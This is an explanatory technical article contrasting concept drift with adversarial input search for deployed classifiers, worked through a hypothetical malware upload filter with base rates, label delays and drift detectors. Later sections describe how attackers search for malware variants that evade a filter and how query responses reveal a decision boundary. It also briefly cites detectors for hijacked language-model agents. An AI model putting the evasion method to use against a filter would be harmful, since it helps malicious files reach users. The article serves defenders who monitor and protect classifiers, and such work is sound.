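# Concept drift and adversarial input search: why they need different monitoring and defence

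## A deployed classifier and the inputs it receives

Concept drift and adversarial input search are two reasons why a classifier that did well in testing starts to make mistakes after deployment. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or card payments into fraud or not fraud. Developers usually train it by fitting it to a large set of examples whose correct class, or label, is already known. Concept drift occurs when the world that produces the inputs changes over time, for reasons unrelated to the classifier, and the classifier no longer fits it. In adversarial input search, a person deliberately tries inputs to find ones that the classifier gets wrong in that person's favour.

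### A filter for uploaded files

A file-sharing service might receive a million uploads a day. Before anyone can download a file, a filter reads it and computes a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the file resembles the harmful files in the training examples more than the harmless ones. The operator chooses a threshold, say 0.8, and the filter blocks every file that scores above it.

To compute the score, the filter first turns the file into a list of numbers, called features, that describe properties such as its size, the layout of its header and the counts of certain strings of text. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of 3.2 million files for testing such filters, describes each Windows program by 2,568 numbers. Each file is then a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the decision boundary is the set of points at which the verdict changes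 from "pass" to "block". The closer a file is to the boundary, the smaller the change that can alter its verdict.

The operator can move the boundary by changing the threshold or by retraining the classifier on different examples. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy classifier that has two features. As the share of harmful examples in training rises, the boundary moves into the region of the harmless files, so the classifier catches more harmful files but also wrongly flags more harmless ones.

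The operator can't set the input distribution, which is how often each kind of file appears among the uploads. It depends on who uploads the files, what software they use and what they want.

Two rates describe how well the filter does. The true positive rate is the share of harmful files that it blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless files that it blocks by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both, so blocking more harmful files also means blocking more harmless ones. Developers tend to choose a tolerable false positive rate first, often 0.1%, and then adjust the threshold to meet it, as *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes for deployed malware detectors. The baseline classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained catches 94.48% of harmful files at a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a filter that receives a million mostly harmless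 files a day would wrongly block about ten thousand of them. The imaginary filter therefore runs at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with an assumed true positive rate of 90%.

### Base rates

The usefulness of those rates depends on the base rate, the share of all uploads that are harmful. If the base rate is 0.1%, then 1,000 of the day's files are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. The filter blocks 900 of the harmful files and lets 100 through. It also blocks 999 harmless files, so more than half of the files it blocks are harmless.

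Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here. The filter makes 1,099 mistakes per million verdicts, so it is right 99.89% of the time. A filter that blocked nothing would make 1,000 mistakes and be slightly more accurate.

The share of blocked files that really are harmful is the filter's precision, and it swings with the base rate even if nothing about the filter changes:

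| Base rate | Harmful files a day | Harmful files blocked | Harmless files blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

Real base rates vary a lot by domain. Kan and colleagues collect estimates of 6% to 10% for Android apps in the period they study, while most web addresses in software download events are malicious. Low base rates lead to many false alerts in published detectors too. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests alarms for language-model agents that an attacker has taken over. One of these detectors ranks attacked sessions above normal ones fairly well, but still raises about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions are attacks.

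Whether poor precision is a problem also depends on the number of alarms. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) looks for malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raised an average of 2.48 true and 2.18 false alarms a day. Its precision was about one half, similar to the imaginary filter's, but a person can check five alarms in a few minutes. The filter's 1,900 blocked files a day are too many to check that way.

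### Why a test result can go out of date

The figures of 90% and 0.1% are averages over files that the developers kept out of training and used to test the classifier before deployment. They apply to later uploads only if those uploads resemble the test files, or more precisely, if both are independent draws from the same distribution. A file service has no guarantee of this.

Kan and colleagues measured how much the assumption can inflate a classifier's measured performance. They evaluated Drebin, a well-known malware detector, using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. Their metric was F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when precision and the true positive rate are both high. When they split the apps into training and test sets at random, Drebin scored 0.85. When they trained it on earlier apps and tested it on later ones, as a real deployment would have to, it scored 0.47.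 A neural network using the same features went from 0.84 to 0.36. The scores fell because malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts some member of almost every family into the training set, whereas a deployed detector will encounter families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

Those apps are old by now, and classifiers don't always decay so quickly. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12 weeks, and it still ranked harmful files above harmless ones almost perfectly. On 75 families absent from training, it scored 0.90 on a summary of precision and true positive rate, compared with more than 0.99 on the full test set. Some of that gap is a base-rate effect, because fewer than one file in a hundred was harmful in the new-family test, compared with half in the full test set. Three months of ordinary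 change seems to have had little effect on this classifier's performance, but the effect of the new families is harder to determine from these scores.

Good ranking can also hide a threshold that produces too many false positives. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a classifier on three months of Windows files and tracked its performance for eleven more. Its AUC, the chance that a random harmful file scores above a random harmless one, never fell below 0.9986. Yet the threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate produced a rate of 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. For the imaginary filter, that would mean blocking about 3,500 or 6,200 harmless files each day instead of 1,000.

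### Late and missing labels

An operator can't measure the two rates from live traffic alone, because both require correct labels and uploads don't come with them.

The label delay is the time between an input's arrival and the arrival of its correct label. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes labels that arrive at once, labels that arrive after a fixed or random delay, and labels that never arrive. For files the delay is long, because labels usually come from the combined verdicts of antivirus products, which need time to detect new threats. Joyce and colleagues looked up each file on VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 such products, within a day of its first appearance and again at least 90 days later. They accepted a file as harmless only if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and as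 harmful only if five or more unrelated products did. The harmful files included 6,315 that no product had flagged at first, so anyone relying on the first day's verdicts would have labelled these harmless. An older survey, *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020), cites waiting times from ten days to more than two years, and a study in which the products took about 19 days to detect most threats.

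A delay of that size weakens any alarm that depends on counting errors. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an alarm triggered by a drop in precision goes off soon after the damage begins if labels are instant, but never goes off during the simulation if they are a month late. The simulation's design partly explains this, since the month takes up 18 of its 20 steps, but the operator of a real filter is in much the same position. If the filter starts to miss an extra 100 harmful files a day and labels take 30 days, 3,000 more get through before the first evidence arrives.

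Some labels never arrive, and which ones are missing depends on the filter's own verdicts. Nobody opens a file once the filter has blocked it, so a wrongly blocked file goes unnoticed unless the uploader complains. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this as a form of censoring and points out that it biases the error estimate, whereas a delay unrelated to the verdict or the label only makes the estimate lag. The paper also considers auditing, which means finding the true labels for a random sample of cases. This is feasible for wrongly blocked files because more than half of the blocked files are harmless. Finding missed files takes much more work. The filter passes about 998,000 files a day, of which 100 are harmful, so an auditor would have to examine about ten thousand passed files to find one miss.

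These problems also occur outside malware detection. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST based on expert workshops and a literature review, list the lack of good ground-truth data as a barrier to checking whether deployed systems still work. Operators therefore rely instead on the inputs and scores, which they can observe immediately. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies, describe shifts in inputs and predictions as stand-ins for performance, which operators can't measure in time.

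### Two ways to start missing files

Suppose the late labels arrive and show that the filter's true positive rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, so it now misses 200 harmful files a day instead of 100. Here are two ways this could have happened.

In one case, a popular compiler (the program that turns source code into a file that runs) gets a new version. Within a few weeks, a large share of developers have switched to it, including those who write harmful programs. Neither the compiler's makers nor its users have the filter in mind. But the new version arranges headers and code differently, so the harmful files it produces look less like the harmful files in the training examples. They score lower, and some of them drop below the threshold.

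In the other, the compilers have not changed. One person has been uploading a hundred copies a day of a harmful file, all of which the filter blocks. This person starts altering the file in ways that leave its function intact, and submits variants until one passes. From then on, the hundred daily copies are copies of that variant. The decision boundary has not moved, and almost all of the other uploads look the same as before. The filter was always wrong about files like this one, and the person found one by searching.

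Canale's measurements suggest that a new compiler can realistically have an effect as large as the one in the story. He trained a neural network on the raw bytes of Windows files and left one family of compilers and tools out of the harmless training examples. The network wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless files from the tools it had trained on and 29.9% of those from the tools it had not. If a tenth of the imaginary service's harmless uploads came from such a compiler, the filter would block nearly 30,000 more of them a day. These are false alarms, whereas the filter in the story misses harmful files, but raising the threshold to reduce the false alarms would lead to missed files too. In Canale's test, no threshold that kept the false positive rate at 1% or below caught any harmful files. A change in the harmful files can also make a filter miss them without any change of threshold. On macOS,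 the AUC of a model that relied on file headers fell from 0.999 to 0.54, barely better than chance, once the harmful files no longer came in the packaging format they had shared in training. The unfamiliar compiler had little effect on a different model, trained on structural features of the Windows files, which still caught 99.2% of harmful files at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The classifier misses the same number of files in both stories, and the literature does not always separate the causes. Naveed and colleagues list drifted data and malicious inputs together as kinds of "out-of-distribution" data, inputs unlike those the model was trained on. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), a study of malware classifiers, notes that it can be extremely hard to tell how much of the error comes from each kind of shift, and that security researchers commonly call all of them concept drift. Rao and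 colleagues do separate monitoring for whether a system still works as intended from monitoring for attacks and misuse, though they acknowledge that their categories overlap.

An operator who sees 200 missed files a day has to decide whether the cause is concept drift, adversarial input search, or a mix of the two, and respond accordingly. To do that, the operator needs to know how the two differ, what evidence each leaves, and which response suits each.

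## Concept drift: definition, kinds and detection

Let X stand for an input, such as the list of features that describes an uploaded file, and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution P_t(X, Y) gives the probability, at time t, of each combination of input and label among the cases that arrive. Concept drift has occurred between times s and t if

P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_s(X, Y)

This definition doesn't include the classifier, so drift can occur without causing extra mistakes. It also doesn't include the reason for the change. By the formula alone, a person who replaces a hundred daily copies of a blocked file with a variant that passes has also changed the distribution, if only slightly. Concept drift differs because nobody is aiming the change at the classifier, but an operator can't tell this from the distribution.

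### Which part of the distribution changes

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) is how often each input arrives, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input. P(Y) is the share of inputs in each class, which is called the base rate for the harmful class. P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs within a class.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. P(Y|X) can also change, so that the right answer for a given input changes.

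These categories overlap, because label shift changes P(Y|X) wherever the two classes share feature lists. Suppose half of the files with a certain list of features are harmful. If the base rate of harmful files doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% and the distribution of features within each class stays the same, the odds that a file with that list is harmful rise from 1:1 to about 2:1, so about two thirds of such files are now harmful.

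Authors disagree about which changes in distribution count as concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) apply the term to any change in the joint distribution. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), others use it only for a change in P(Y|X), which they also call real drift, and call a change in P(X) virtual drift or data drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven names for a change in P(Y|X) alone. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) instead separates real from virtual drift by whether P(X|Y) changes. If a new compiler changes how harmful files look, that is real drift by this definition but may be only virtual drift by the usual one.

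The term "virtual drift" is misleading, because a change in P(X) alone can badly degrade a fixed classifier's performance, as happened when Canale's network was given programs built with unfamiliar compilers.

### Four changes at the file service

The new compiler in the earlier example changes which files arrive, but not whether a given program is harmful. If X is the whole file, this is covariate shift. If X is the list of features, P(Y|X) can also change, because different files can share the same list. For example, an odd header layout may once have come almost entirely from malware authors, but the new compiler now gives ordinary programs the same layout. A file with this layout is then less likely to be harmful than before. Both descriptions are correct, but because the filter works with features, its accuracy can fall even when every file's label stays the same.

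Now suppose that the share of harmful files doubles while each class looks the same, which is called label shift. The filter still catches 90% of harmful files and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. But it now misses 200 harmful files a day instead of 100, the same number as when its true positive rate fell to 80%. Its precision rises from 47.4% to 64.3%. An operator who counted only the missed files would think that the filter had got worse.

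The service might also change its rules, for example by banning programs that mine cryptocurrency, which it used to allow. The same files arrive as often as before, but the correct label for these programs changes. This is a change in P(Y|X) with no change in P(X), so no test on the uploads alone could reveal it. An operator who wrote the new rule already knows about the change, but one who takes labels from antivirus products may find out late that their makers have reclassified a type of program.

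A broken parser can also look like drift. The parser is the code that reads a file and produces its features, and a faulty update might make it write zero for every header field. The recorded features then change overnight and the filter may make many more mistakes, but this is a data fault rather than drift because the incoming files and their correct labels are the same as before. To check for it, the operator can run stored files through the old and new parsers. If the features differ for the same file, the fault is in the parser, and the remedy is to repair it. Retraining would fit the filter to the faulty features, so the filter would fail once somebody repaired the parser.

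### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

In sudden drift, the distribution changes at one moment, as when a ban on mining programs takes effect. In gradual drift, old and new cases arrive side by side during a transition, as when developers move to a new compiler over several weeks. Cerqueira and colleagues simulate such a transition by drawing each case from the new distribution with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1. They distinguish this from incremental drift, in which a single distribution changes continuously, without mixing old and new cases.

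In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns. For example, the file service might receive mostly office software on weekdays and mostly games at weekends. The broader definition counts this as drift because Saturday's distribution differs from Friday's. *Learning from Data Streams* would not count it as drift, because it defines drift as an unforeseeable change and treats hot summers and cold winters as part of the concept. Under either definition, an operator who compares each day with the day before will get an alarm every weekend, and can avoid it by comparing Saturdays with earlier Saturdays.

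Comparing neighbouring days can miss gradual drift, because the change from one day to the next can stay too small to detect while the total becomes large. Comparing each day with a fixed reference period solves this, but it keeps producing alarms about changes the operator has already dealt with.

### Counting mistakes

The most direct way to detect harmful drift is to watch the classifier's error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, is a simple and well-known example, and Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, give its rule. After i labelled cases, let p be the share that the classifier got wrong, and let

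s = sqrt(p(1 − p)/i)

This s is the standard deviation of p, roughly the amount by which p would vary through chance alone. DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 s_min, and an alarm when

p + s ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

Suppose a classifier has made 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and this is its best record so far. Then p_min is 5% and s_min is about 0.69%, so the warning comes at 6.4% and the alarm at 7.1%. Because p is an average over all cases since the start, it dilutes any recent deterioration. An error rate of about 8% over the next 1,000 cases would barely trigger the alarm.

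For the file filter, this rule works badly even if every label arrives at once. Most of the filter's 1,099 mistakes a day are harmless files that it blocks, so missing 100 more harmful files a day raises its overall error rate only from 0.110% to 0.120%. With one normal day as its best record, DDM would take about a week to raise the alarm. If the operator applied DDM to the harmful files alone, the error rate would rise from 10% to 20%, and DDM would raise the alarm after about 240 harmful files, or six hours. Sethi and Kantardzic mention a detector that tracks the true and false positive rates separately for this reason.

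Other error monitors use past results differently. CUSUM keeps a running total of how far each result exceeds a tolerated level, resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a limit. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and checks whether it can be split at a point where the averages before and after differ by more than chance would explain. If so, it drops the older results from the window so that they no longer affect the average.

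All of these methods need a steady supply of correct labels. Sethi and Kantardzic estimated in 2017 that labelling 0.5% of the tweets then posted each day would cost $50,000 a day. Even when labelling is affordable, the delay in getting labels is usually an obstacle. If labels arrive a month late, DDM's detection time rises from six hours to a month and six hours.

### Comparing samples of inputs or scores

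Without labels, an operator can still compare a recent sample of inputs or scores with a reference sample from a period when the classifier worked. A two-sample test checks whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single number, such as the filter's score. For each possible score x, let F_ref(x) be the share of reference files that score x or less, and F_new(x) the same share among recent files. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two:

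D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

For two samples of n files each, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if D exceeds 1.358 sqrt(2/n). With 1,000 files in each sample, the threshold is 0.061. If 60% of the reference files but only 52% of the recent ones score below 0.1, then D is at least 0.08 and the test raises an alarm.

At the 5% level, one test in twenty gives a false alarm when nothing has changed. An operator who tests the score daily should expect one about every three weeks. If the operator also tests each of the 2,568 features that describe a Windows program, those tests will give about 128 false alarms a day on average, unless each uses a much stricter level.

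Large samples cause a different problem. With a million files in each sample, the critical value falls to 0.0019, so the test raises an alarm when about 0.2% of the scores have moved, even if they moved from 0.01 to 0.02 and no verdict changed. But doubling the share of harmful files from 0.1% to 0.2% can change D by at most 0.001. The test would need about 3.7 million files in each sample to detect that change, even if the filter separated the two classes perfectly. The new compiler would probably set off an alarm, but mainly because of the harmless files built with it, since the hundred harmful files that newly get through are only one upload in ten thousand. Sethi and Kantardzic make the general point that tests on the whole input distribution are poor at tracking changes in a rare class.

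The KS test handles one number at a time, so it can miss a change in how features go together. Say that large files used to have many text strings and small ones few, and now it is the other way round. The distribution of file sizes and the distribution of string counts might both be exactly as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a two-sample test for whole lists of features. It requires a kernel k(a, b), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution P, and z and z′ from the recent distribution Q, then

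MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(x, z)]

where E stands for the average. In words, it is the average similarity within the reference sample plus the average similarity within the recent sample, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the averages within the samples are 0.60 and 0.58 and the average between them is 0.50, the result is 0.18. If the samples come from the same distribution, files are as similar across the samples as within them and the result is close to zero. With the kernel above, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

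To decide how large a value should trigger an alarm, the operator can pool the two samples, split the pool at random many times, and compute MMD for each split. An observed value larger than 95% of the random ones is significant at the 5% level. The method takes a lot of computation because it compares files in pairs, and two samples of 10,000 files contain about 200 million pairs. It also depends on σ, the distance at which two files stop counting as similar. If σ is badly chosen, all files look alike or none do, and real changes can't be distinguished from random variation.

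A detector that works without labels can miss some kinds of drift. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 drift detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced a change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each kind of change. When they abruptly reordered the features, a detector that follows only the inputs came first on every dataset. When they gave one class the label of another, its average rank was 13.1 out of 14. It could not have detected this change, because the inputs stayed the same. It did equally badly when they removed some examples of one class, even though this changes the mix of inputs and so could have been detected.

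DDM ranked near the middle in most of these tests. STEPD, another error monitor, was among the best. It compares accuracy on a recent batch with accuracy since the start. Most detectors scored lower on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. The error monitors received a correct label right after every prediction, which Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. Their lead would shrink or vanish if labels arrived long after the predictions.

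### Counting inputs near the boundary

A change in the inputs does most of its damage where it moves cases across the decision boundary. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore proposed to monitor margin density, the share of inputs that lie close to the boundary, where the classifier is least certain. Their method is called MD3. For a linear classifier that computes w·x + b and gives its verdict by the sign of the result,

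MD = (number of inputs with |w·x + b| ≤ 1) / (number of inputs)

For a classifier that outputs probabilities, they count inputs whose two class probabilities differ by no more than a chosen amount, typically 0.5. With two classes, a difference of at most 0.5 means a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The file filter's threshold is 0.8, so its operator would count scores around that value, perhaps from 0.7 to 0.9.

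MD3 updates the margin density with each new input, giving less weight to older ones. It signals possible drift if the density moves up or down by more than a set number of standard deviations from its value on the training data. It requests labels only after such an alarm, for the next batch of inputs to arrive. If accuracy on that batch has fallen by enough, it confirms the drift and retrains the classifier; if not, the alarm has used one batch of labels without leading to retraining.

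This gives the filter's operator a better chance of detecting the change than a KS test on all scores. Suppose 3,000 files a day normally score between 0.7 and 0.9. If 100 harmful files drop into that band from higher scores, the count rises by about 3%. If files arrive independently, that is 1.8 standard deviations of the normal daily count, just below the threshold of two that Sethi and Kantardzic used in their experiments.

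An illustration of the method uses a linear classifier and artificial points in two dimensions. Shifting the points away from the classifier's boundary did not change the error rate and barely changed the margin density. Shifting them just as far towards the boundary raised the error rate by 5 percentage points and the margin density by 42. The Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was the same in both cases, so an alarm based on it could not have distinguished the harmful shift from the harmless one.

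In one of Sethi and Kantardzic's tests, though, the points crossed the boundary and ended up far from it. The error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the margin density hardly changed. They consider such changes rare in practice and suggest a separate method for detecting novel inputs. Their view may be reasonable for ordinary drift, but it is less reassuring when someone is choosing the inputs.

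### Alarms about familiar and unfamiliar recordings

A monitor can also check each input's distance from the training data instead of comparing periods. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for classifiers that separate genuine speech recordings from synthetic imitations. The classifier turns each recording into a list of 1,024 numbers before computing a score. The monitor measures how far this list lies from those of the genuine and fake training recordings, allowing for how much each group varies in each direction. A recording counts as close to a group if it falls within the distance that covers 95% of that group's training recordings. A new recording that is close to exactly one group gets an automatic verdict, while a person reviews any that is close to both or neither.

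They tested the monitor on four classifiers, made by training two designs on each of two public benchmarks. The test recordings came from both benchmarks and from a third, more realistic collection. One classifier accepted 59.43% of the fakes from the benchmark it was not trained on. With the monitor, the share accepted without review fell to 0.15%, and it stayed below 1% in every combination they tried.

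This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor in that example sent 99.7% of all recordings to review, and a rule that sends everything to review stops every fake. Prokeš and colleagues acknowledge that the gain comes from handling fewer recordings automatically, which they consider an acceptable trade-off in forensic work.

Genuine recordings caused many of the alarms, even when the test recordings came from the benchmark the classifier was trained on. On the newer benchmark, the monitor flagged 78% and 81% of recordings for the two classifiers trained on it. This was partly because of fakes made with unfamiliar methods, but genuine recordings also differed from the training data, presumably because of different audio compression and recording conditions. An alarm from this monitor is therefore weak evidence of a new kind of fake.

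An alarm is also weak evidence that the classifier has made a mistake. One classifier trained on the older benchmark accepted 3.2% of that benchmark's fakes as genuine and, judging by its other results, rejected almost no genuine recordings. The monitor flagged 17.9% of the recordings, so at least four fifths of its alarms must have been for recordings that the classifier got right.

### Monitoring harm directly

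If many drifts are harmless, an operator might prefer an alarm that goes off only for the harmful ones. An alarm based on counting the model's mistakes does this, but it needs many true labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of true labels needed by adding labels from a second model and using a few true labels to correct for that model's mistakes.

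Their monitor follows risk, the average loss per case. The loss can be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct verdict, so that risk is simply the error rate. The operator sets a tolerance, and harm means that the average risk since deployment exceeds the original risk by more than that tolerance. At each step, the monitor estimates the current risk as

R = ηA + (B − ηC)

Here A is the average loss on inputs without true labels, computed with the second model's labels. B and C are both average losses on the labelled inputs, but B uses the true labels and C uses the second model's. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. If that model's labels make the loss too low, A and C are too low by the same amount on average, and the error cancels. The estimate is therefore correct on average however bad the second model is, though a good one makes it less noisy.

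The monitor then puts a margin of uncertainty around its estimates and raises an alarm only when the lowest plausible value of the average risk since deployment exceeds the highest plausible value of the original risk plus the tolerance. The margins hold simultaneously at every step, so the operator can check after each one and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. The repeated KS test has no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at a generous 25% in their main experiments.

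The monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. In an image test, increasing noise in the pictures pushed the risk past the tolerated level at step 600. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a version that used only the true labels. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the test. Another test monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, or about step 530 with true labels alone. When a stronger model supplied the extra labels, it came at about step 450.

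The extra labels brought the alarm forward by 30 or 40 steps, but the alarm still came well over a hundred steps after the harm began. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole deployment. If a filter works well for a year and its risk then rises by twice the tolerance, the average won't exceed the limit until another year has passed. Zhang and colleagues intend the method for lasting deterioration, and point to other methods that track the risk at each moment. An operator could also restart the average every month.

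A more basic problem for the file filter is that the guarantee requires the labelled inputs to be a random sample of what arrives, and the filter's own verdicts affect which files get labelled. Even a random sample would contain only one harmful file in a thousand. The operator could instead track the risk among blocked files, where labels are easier to get, but that would not measure the risk among files that pass.

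### Responding to drift

Once an operator has confirmed that the filter is performing worse and has ruled out a data fault, the response depends on what has changed. The mildest response is to recalibrate, which means changing how the filter converts scores into verdicts without changing the classifier that computes them. This works if the classifier still ranks harmful files above harmless ones. Canale's classifier still did so after its false positive rate had risen, so a higher threshold would probably have been enough.

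Recalibration also suits label shift. If the filter's scores were true probabilities, the operator could multiply each file's odds by the factor by which the class odds changed. When the base rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the odds for a file with a score of two thirds rise from 2:1 to about 4:1. Its new score is about 0.8, which is the threshold.

Reweighting changes the classifier itself, by retraining it on the old examples with some counting more than others. Under covariate shift, each example x receives the weight P_new(x)/P_old(x), so inputs that have become more common count more. Under label shift, the weight is P_new(y)/P_old(y), which in the example makes each harmful file count twice as much. An operator can do this without labelling any recent inputs, provided the shift is of the assumed kind and the operator can estimate the weights. But reweighting can't add examples that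 the old data lack, such as files from the new compiler if none were in the training set.

After the rule changes, the old files may still be a good sample of what people upload, with only their labels out of date. The operator can then relabel them. If the new rule bans mining programs, for example, the operator must find the ones labelled harmless in the training data and change their labels. This can be quick if a simple search finds them, but slow if a person has to inspect each file.

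In the remaining cases, the operator retrains the classifier on recent labelled inputs. This is the most general response and usually the most expensive. A random sample of 10,000 recent uploads would contain about ten harmful files, too few to learn from, so the operator would have to look for more or keep older harmful files in the training set.

All of these responses assume that recent data are representative of future data. A new threshold is right for next week only if next week's files score like those used to set it, and retraining on files from the new compiler helps only if such files keep arriving. The assumption often fails for ordinary reasons, for example when the recent data come from a holiday week or contain few labels for blocked files. These sampling errors can reduce accuracy considerably, but the operator can collect a better sample and try again, because the uploads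 don't change in response to the update.

In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), Sethi and Kantardzic observe that most methods for handling drift assume it is a benign change that updating the model can fix, and that it is independent of the deployed classifier. Both assumptions hold when a new compiler rearranges file headers, since its makers will not rearrange them again because a file service has retrained its filter. But someone who chooses files based on the filter's verdicts may well respond to the retrained filter by searching again, and may even have supplied some of the files used to retrain it.

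## Adversarial input search: definition, course and detection

An adversarial input search usually starts from an input that a classifier gets right and looks for a version that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a filter blocks a harmful file x₀, and let A(x₀) be the set of versions of x₀ that still do the same harm. The search succeeds when an attacker finds a version in A(x₀) that the filter passes. Unlike concept drift, a search needs a classifier to target, and it can succeed without any change in other people's inputs.

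A description of a search must include the attacker's goal and knowledge, the changes allowed to an input, and the query budget, which is the number of inputs the attacker can submit. An attacker targeting a filter wants it to accept an input it should block. With an image classifier that has a thousand classes, the attacker may want any wrong class or one in particular.

Attackers differ in what they know about the system. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the classifier itself, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and read the responses. A response may contain only the classifier's verdict or its score as well. Some attackers also know how the operator monitors for searches, and those who adjust their search to that monitoring are called adaptive attackers.

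For images, researchers usually allow any change smaller than some distance ε, chosen so that a person would still see the same thing. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, count a search for a target class t as successful if

f(x_n) = t and ‖x_n − x₀‖ < ε

where x₀ is the original picture and x_n is the last one submitted. They put the number of queries this takes at between a thousand and a million. For programs, distance is a poor guide to what is allowed, because changing one byte can break a program while a large rearrangement may leave its function intact.

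### Average loss and worst-case loss

If the loss is again 1 for each mistake and drift changes the distribution of cases from P to Q, the filter's new error rate is the average loss under Q:

E_Q[loss(f(X), Y)]

The matching quantity for a search is

E_P[max over x in A(X) of loss(f(x), Y)]

In adversarial input search, the starting inputs still come from the old distribution, but each one counts as a mistake if the classifier gets any allowed version of it wrong.

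Under drift, a filter that errs on 0.1% of ordinary inputs keeps an error rate near 0.1% until the distribution has moved. If 2% of the inputs then come from a new source and the rest are as before, the rate can rise to at most about 2.1%, and only if the filter is wrong about everything from the new source. An attacker doesn't have to wait for the distribution to move. If the filter blocks 99.9% of the allowed versions of a harmful file, a random version has a 0.1% chance of getting through, but the worst-case loss for that file is 1 because at least one version passes. An attacker who has found such a version can cause more errors at will by uploading more copies of it.

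The worst-case formula leaves out the query budget, so it describes an attacker with unlimited time. An attacker who tried versions blindly, each with an independent 0.1% chance of passing, would have a 63% chance of success after 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance after about 4,600. Using the system's responses to choose the next version can make the search much shorter.

Ordinary training does little about worst-case inputs. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) explains that training adjusts the classifier to reduce its average loss over many examples, whereas an attacker adjusts one input to increase the loss without changing the classifier.

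### Noise, unusual inputs and poisoning

In a search, the attacker's choice of input depends on the classifier, so a filter with a different boundary would lead the attacker to a different file. Random noise, such as the grain in a photograph taken at night, doesn't depend on the classifier.

Noise also does less damage than a deliberate change of the same size. For a linear classifier with n features, a change in the most effective direction moves the score about √n times as far as a typical random change of equal length. With the 2,568 features that describe a Windows program, the ratio is about 51. A classifier that withstands a lot of noise can therefore still fail when someone makes a small deliberate change.

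An unusual input, such as a file from a new compiler, can appear without an adversarial search. An attacker's final file may also differ so little from ordinary files that a test for unusual inputs would miss it.

In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the examples used to train or update the classifier, which moves its decision boundary. In an adversarial input search, the attacker looks for inputs that get past the existing boundary. A search can turn into poisoning if the operator later retrains the classifier on files that got through and labels them harmless.

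### How responses give away the boundary

Suppose a classifier accepts every number below some boundary, and an attacker knows that it accepts 0 and rejects 1,000. The attacker first queries 500. If the classifier accepts it, the boundary must lie between 500 and 1,000. Each later query is halfway between the highest accepted and the lowest rejected value. If the boundary is at 618.3, the queries are 500, 750, 625, 562.5, 593.75, 609.38, 617.19, 621.09, 619.14 and 618.16. After these ten queries, the attacker knows that the boundary lies between 618.16 and 619.14, a range of 1,000/2¹⁰, or just under 1.

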